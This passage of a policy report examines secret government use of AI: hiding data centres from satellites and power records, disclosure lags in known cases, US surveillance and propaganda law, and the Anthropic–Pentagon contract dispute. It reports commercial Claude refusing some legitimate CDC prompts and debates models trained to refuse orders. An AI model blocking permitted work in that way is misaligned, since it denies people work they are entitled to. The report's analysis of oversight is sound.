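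Electricity records can also reveal a data centre, because it draws nearly the same power day and night, while an office uses much less after dark. Some factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, however. The American government has identified 137 mining sites, which average 75 MW and reach 500 MW, so a steady load of 130 MW justifies a closer look at a site but does not prove what is inside.

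Investigators also need the utility's cooperation to see these records, and a state hiding a data centre can tell its utilities to withhold them. It can also power the data centre without using the grid. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, which would be enough for this site.

### Would anyone find it?

Published estimates cover how large a data centre must be before somebody is likely to notice it, but not the probability or speed of discovery. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, if nobody has tried to hide them. They rely on a test of software that Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images. The software found every site in his sample above 10 MW and missed all four below. One test with four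 small sites is weak evidence for a threshold, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the larger ones would be difficult to hide. They don't estimate how likely such sites are to be discovered or how long it would take. Both would depend on how well intelligence agencies can detect them by combining every method, which outsiders can hardly judge.

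Combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. If n independent methods each have a chance q of finding a site, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

Three independent methods that each have a 40% chance of finding a hidden data center would together find it 78% of the time. But satellites and aircraft both observe only the outside of a building, so a data center in a mine could escape both. Satellite images and chip sales records are a better pair, because hiding a data center underground doesn't change the sales records.

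A state could also build a data center under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater site could support training on 100,000 H100s, but only under demanding conditions. Its builders would need large pressure vessels, which few factories make, and ships to lay the power cables, which other vessels can track by their radio signals. The site would be much harder to detect after construction. Its heat would probably show only in very shallow or calm water, though maintenance visits might still reveal it. Mines and excavated caverns would be easier to maintain, and the builders could disguise the work as ordinary mining.

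The public might not learn about hidden government use of AI even if someone detects it. A foreign intelligence service that finds a secret data centre may prefer to watch it quietly, as Soviet intelligence did with the Manhattan Project.

### Dispersed sites and ordinary data centres

A state could divide 100,000 chips among 100 sites of 1,000 instead of building one large site. Each site would use about as much electricity as a large commercial building and have the same kind of cooling. Having to exchange data over long distances would slow training, but researchers are developing methods that need less communication.

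Dispersal also creates more opportunities for mistakes. If each of 100 sites had an independent 1% chance of discovery, there would be a 63% chance that somebody would find at least one. A hundred sites also need more builders, technicians and guards than one site does, and any of them might talk. But a discovery would reveal much less, because an inspector who found one room of 1,000 chips would have little reason to suspect 99 others. Small data centres are also common. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 MW, compared with 335 to 1,325 that draw more than 10 MW.

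A state that only wants to run a finished model can hide its work even more easily. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Two ordinary servers with eight H100s each have 1.28 terabytes of GPU memory, enough to run a copy. Serving thousands of users would require more servers, but these could sit in a publicly known data centre. No satellite could have distinguished Microsoft's isolated copy of GPT-4 from the company's other work.

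A government could also hide the training of a secret model by doing it at a publicly known site, using its own supercomputers or those of a cooperative cloud company. The site's chip count and electricity use would look normal, so checking them would not reveal the training.

Somebody needs inside access to known computers to find out what they are doing. Proposed agreements would use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and repeats of declared training runs to check that the owner described them honestly. Baker and colleagues also propose checking buildings for hidden rooms. These measures need the owner's consent, and no intelligence agency is likely to let foreign inspectors watch its classified work. Without such an agreement, outsiders have to rely on contracts and on people who know about the work and are willing to talk.

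### How the known cases came to light

The following cases come from the earlier sections. Where nobody outside knows when the use began, the lag runs from the earliest known trace.

| Case | What revealed it | Began | Public learned | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI in Sable Spear | Press | 2019 | May 2024 | About 5 years |
| Unit 8200's model of spoken Arabic | Press, from security sources | After November 2022 | March 2025 | Up to 28 months |
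| GoLaxy's fake people (unconfirmed) | Leaked documents | By January 2024 | 2025 | More than a year |
| Bogus Bylines (Iran) | Developer | July 2025 | October 2026 | About 15 months |
| Burke Institute (Russia) | Developer | September 2025 | August 2026 | About 11 months |
| Chinese campaign against Takaichi | Developer | October 2025 | February 2026 | About 4 months |
| Claude in the Venezuela raid | Press, from unnamed sources | January 2026 | February 2026 | About 6 weeks |
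| DeepSeek R1 in Hangzhou's City Brain | Official statement | January 2025 at the earliest | February 2025 | Weeks |
| Claude in the Iran war | Press, from unnamed sources | February 2026 | March 2026 | Under a week |
| Isolated GPT-4 for American agencies | Company statement | May 2024 | May 2024 | 5 days |
| Claude Gov | Company statement | Unknown | June 2025 | Unknown |
| The NSA's use of Mythos | Press, from unnamed sources | Unknown | April 2026 | Unknown |
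| Mali's Lakana 360 | Developer | Unknown | 2026 | Unknown |
| DeepSeek for the Chinese army | Procurement records | Unknown | 2025 | Possibly none, since a tender comes before delivery |

People revealed most of the cases in the table, either by talking to journalists or by typing their plans into another company's chatbot. None came to light through a watermark, a text detector or a satellite image, partly because the table contains no hidden frontier model. Satellites and chip counts would help most in detecting that kind of secret.

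The table is a poor guide to how long secrets last. It contains only uses that somebody discovered or announced, which makes the lags look too short, especially when the record covers only a few years. If a government began one secret use of AI every month from January 2023, and half became public after six months and half after five years, the true average lag would be 33 months. At the end of 2026, however, every publicly known use would have a lag of six months, because the others would still be secret. Sable Spear can appear in the table with a lag of five years only because it began in 2019.

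The cases that AI developers report overrepresent careless users of American services. The reported lags between use and disclosure may also be too short, because they are measured from the earliest activity that investigators could find. The earliest article OpenAI found from the invented Iranian journalists is from July 2025, but the operators may have been working for months before an editor accepted one.

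## What limits what governments can do with AI in secret?

Courts can usually stop an unlawful programme only if somebody it affects sues, and people can't sue over a programme they have never heard of. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, in February 2013, the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers and human rights groups who brought it could not show that the NSA would intercept their messages. Four months later, Edward Snowden's leak revealed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under a different law. A secret court had been approving the collection since 2006, and members of the congressional intelligence committees knew about it. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that this second law had never authorised it.

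Rules about secret uses of AI depend mainly on people already inside the programme, such as officials who follow the rules without being watched, inspectors with clearance, or a supplier's staff.

### American law on propaganda and surveillance

The covert action statute (50 U.S.C. § 3093) governs attempts to influence conditions abroad when the United States means to hide its role. The president must approve each operation in a written finding. Subsection (f) bars any covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". The ban applies whether a person or a language model writes the propaganda.

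However, the ban depends on intent. If an American agency planted web pages for readers in Manila and a chatbot repeated them to a voter in Ohio, the agency would not have broken the ban unless it had meant to reach Americans. The statute also excludes "traditional" military activities, and section 1631 of the defence authorisation act for 2020 counts clandestine military operations in the information environment as such. The Pentagon therefore needs no presidential finding for them, though it must brief the congressional defence committees every quarter. The military's campaign against China's Covid-19 vaccine, which began a few months after that law passed, appears to have been an operation of this kind.

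Other laws limit propaganda aimed at Americans, whether open or secret. 22 U.S.C. § 1461-1a bars only the State Department and the agency that runs Voice of America from spending money to influence public opinion in the United States. Under 10 U.S.C. § 2241a, the Pentagon may not spend money for "publicity or propaganda purposes within the United States" without specific legal authority. Neither law requires an agency to disclose that it used AI.

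Surveillance law has a larger gap. The government generally needs a court order to intercept Americans' communications inside the country, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court required a warrant to obtain a person's location history from a phone company. But data brokers sell similar information to anyone. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for data it bought, and in January 2024 Wyden released a letter in which the NSA acknowledged buying Americans' internet records. The House passed a bill that year to close the gap, but it lapsed without a Senate vote.

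AI makes this gap more important, because a language model can combine several brokers' files into a dossier on each person, as Mali's platform does with phone records. Britain regulates the same practice more tightly. Under Part 7 of its Investigatory Powers Act, an intelligence agency generally needs a warrant, approved by a judge, to keep a bulk set of personal data, even if it bought the data. (A 2024 amendment relaxed this for data that people have little reason to consider private.)

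Because it receives secret reports, Congress can limit a programme that nobody outside government knows about. The president must keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities (50 U.S.C. § 3091), and the committees can cut a programme's funding in a classified budget. For the most sensitive covert actions, however, the president may limit notice to eight members of Congress.

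Members of the congressional intelligence committees can object to secret programs, but they can't tell voters why. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper replied, "No, sir." Wyden knew this was false but could not say so. Members also depend on agencies to tell them what is worth asking about. A data centre costing billions would have to appear in a budget somewhere, but a briefing is unlikely to mention an analyst's afternoon experiment with a downloaded model.

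### The withdrawn list of prohibited uses

For about 19 months, the United States had a published list of things its security agencies must not do with AI. The list was in a framework that accompanied National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, to infer a person's religion or politics from biometric data alone, or to remove human control from a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. They also could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained oversight.

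That list is no longer in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, rescinds the old memorandum "and associated guidance". EPIC, a privacy group, points out in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the replacement has no equivalent framework. EPIC also objects that the new memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of American "citizens", although noncitizens in the country have constitutional rights too.

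The new memorandum forbids security agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and it holds commanders and agency heads responsible. But a ban on unlawful surveillance adds little where surveillance is already lawful, as buying data often is. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, so some of the current rules may be secret.

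The old list was also weaker than it looked. Some of its prohibitions covered only conduct that was already unlawful, and since it was a president's policy, the next president could cancel it. The same is true of the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't ban such weapons. Trump's memorandum ordered an update of that directive. In a note to clients, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring said the update could radically change American policy on AI in warfare.

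### Disclosure rules stop at national security

The main rules that would make governments reveal or regulate their AI leave out the uses most likely to be secret.

| Rule | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 13960 (2020) | Yearly public lists of agencies' AI uses | Section 9: defence and national security systems |
| EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) | AI sold or used in the European Union | Article 2(3): systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" |
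| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Article 3(2): states need not apply it to protecting national security; Article 3(4): national defence |
| China's interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Services offered to the public | Article 2: AI that an organisation uses without offering it to the public |

The EU Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so if a spy agency shares its system with ordinary police, the Act applies to the police use. But under Article 49(4), high-risk policing, migration and border systems are registered in a part of the EU database that the public can't see. The Council of Europe's convention exempts security activities on the condition that they are consistent with international human rights law, but it gives outsiders no way to inspect them.

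Mandatory disclosure is imperfect. Atkinson and O'Bryan note that auditors have found American agencies' lists of AI systems incomplete or inaccurate. An agency can also lawfully leave out a system by classifying it as a national security system, and outsiders would have trouble challenging that classification if they don't know the system exists.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) is the fullest public account of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. It also states that the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had been using Anthropic's Claude Gov models since March 2025, about three months before the public heard of them. Anthropic's announcement of the models did not include that date.

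The department used Claude under a policy with fewer restrictions than the public one. The policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were purely contractual. Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores or the prompts, alter the model, or shut it down.

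In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses" (other officials said "all lawful purposes"). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

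Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged draft contract language for three months. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also wrote that AI changed what surveillance could do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. Lin later observed that the two threats contradicted each other, because the second would have treated the company as essential to national security.

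Trump announced the government-wide ban on Anthropic's products about an hour before the deadline. Soon afterwards Hegseth ordered the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." The formal designation letter arrived later that day.

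Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a war, and said the company had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Amodei had already told the department that the company did not object to that use.

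### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws, and the courts reached opposite conclusions.

In California, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law at issue, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, leaving only its claim that it could not trust the company. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process and exceeded the statute. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The government was likely to fight the ruling, according to the Associated Press report *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026).

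The other case, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, two of the three judges doubted they could second-guess Hegseth. One of them, Neomi Rao, called the model "a fundamental black box". On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job.

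On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation stands until it does.

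Other developers accepted the Pentagon's terms or something close to them. OpenAI made its own deal within hours of the ban. In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater". It is unclear from the phrase "lawful operational use" in the Pentagon's May agreements whether any of the eight companies negotiated further limits. Anthropic's reported contract with the NSA, which left out the "any lawful use" clause, suggests that terms can vary considerably in private.

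### Should a supplier be able to say no?

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a president and Congress can outlaw any use of AI it dislikes, but neither can replace the head of a company. If Anthropic may forbid the use of its model in autonomous weapons, another supplier could forbid the use of its model to defend Taiwan. Commanders also need to know before a battle which tools will be available. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) accepts that a company is free to criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that Lin's ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

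The best argument for Anthropic begins with gaps in the law. If an agency can lawfully buy Americans' location data and have a model build a file on each of them, a contract allowing "all lawful uses" permits this. Congress may eventually close the gap, but until then a restriction in the contract could be the only rule against it. The supplier also knows from its own tests where the model fails. A condition of sale is much weaker than a veto, because the customer can buy from another supplier, as the Pentagon did.

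The accountability argument is much more convincing for uses the public knows about. Voters can't judge a secret surveillance programme or elect somebody to end it, as they could with a published policy on autonomous weapons. A different weakness in Anthropic's argument is that the company could not have detected a breach of its terms on a classified network. The contract would have worked only if the department's own lawyers and officials took it seriously, or if one of them reported a violation. Its main public benefit may have been accidental, since the dispute produced a court record that revealed what Claude Gov's monitoring could do and when the Pentagon began using it.

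A supplier's refusal also matters less when there are more suppliers. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the number of developers cleared for the most highly classified networks rose from one to eight in May. Suppose each of n suppliers independently has a chance r of refusing a task. The chance that they all refuse is

r^n.

If each supplier has a 50% chance of refusing a task, an agency with one supplier is blocked half the time, but an agency with eight is blocked only 0.4% of the time. Even if each had a 90% chance of refusing, at least one of the eight would agree 57% of the time. These figures assume that suppliers decide independently, which is not really true. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, and similar staff pressure could make several companies refuse together. An agency could then turn to an open-weight model, which it could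 use without anyone's consent.

Trump's June memorandum further weakens suppliers' limits. It directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "prevent use of" an AI system the military depends on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring reads this as an order to drop companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

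Chinese developers are even less able to refuse. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work and keep its secrets, so a company that publicly fought the security services, as Anthropic fought the Pentagon, would probably be breaking the law.

### Proposals and what they could reach

Most proposals for AI oversight focus on what companies build, so they would do less to limit what a government does with a model once it has one.

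| Proposal | Hidden use | Early access | Hidden model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government evaluators inside companies | No | They would see it, but report to the government | Only one built at a company |
| Cleared independent assessors | Only if they can read an agency's logs | Yes | Only if somebody submits it |
| Whistleblower channels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Models trained to refuse unlawful orders | Some of it | Some misuse of the model | Only if its builders want this |
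| Agreements with inspections of chips | No | No | Yes, if its training is large enough |

In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Amodei proposed placing government evaluators inside companies. They would make it harder for a developer to hide a dangerous model from the state. They might also learn that the company had given an intelligence agency early access to a model, but the public would hear of it only if the evaluators were allowed to publish. The evaluators could also increase the government's early access, because they would be government employees working with unreleased models.

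An assessor who works for neither the company nor the deciding agency would be a better check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors for the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409. The director of the NSA both helps to set that benchmark's standard and decides which models meet it. The centres have cleared staff and secure buildings, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. But they depend on contracts from the Pentagon and other agencies, so they are more independent of AI companies than of the government. The proposal also covers only model assessments. To find hidden use, an assessor would need to read prompts and answers on classified networks, and somebody would have to stop those networks from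 deleting them.

Whistleblowers can expose all three kinds of secret, because every secret programme has staff. An American intelligence employee or contractor can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible, but the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it, and Congress obtained it only after its existence became public. The channel is also better suited to reporting illegal activity than to objecting to policy. An analyst who thinks a lawful programme is dangerous may have no protected way to tell the public, and an engineer at an AI company may never learn how a classified customer uses the model.

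A model trained to refuse unlawful orders would keep that limit even on an isolated network its developer can't access, which is why the proposal appeals to people who worry about AI-enabled coups. But a model has only the information users give it, so it can't tell whether a court order exists. It may also help with a harmless-looking part of an unlawful plan, as Claude did when it built software for Iran's surveillance units. The government can also choose a different model or retrain this one.

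Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, America's public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic had to work with the agency to restore legitimate uses. A model cautious enough to obstruct a secret police force may also obstruct people studying an epidemic, and a customer with a good reason for one exception can use it to argue for others.

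Three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, and none had become law. The AI policy publication Transformer compared them in "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

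These measures mostly govern what companies may build and release, so they would do little to reveal an agency's use of a model already on the market. The MONITOR Act might cover a model that a company built secretly for an intelligence agency, but only if handing it over counted as a release. A law aimed at hidden use could instead require a court order for bulk analysis of purchased data, for example, or make agencies report every use of a frontier model to the committees that oversee them.

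International agreements could restrict the largest training projects if states allowed inspectors to count chips, but they could hardly restrict the use of a finished model. Arms control has precedents for both. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases and watched the destruction of weapons they could count. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it while building a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large it was after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989.
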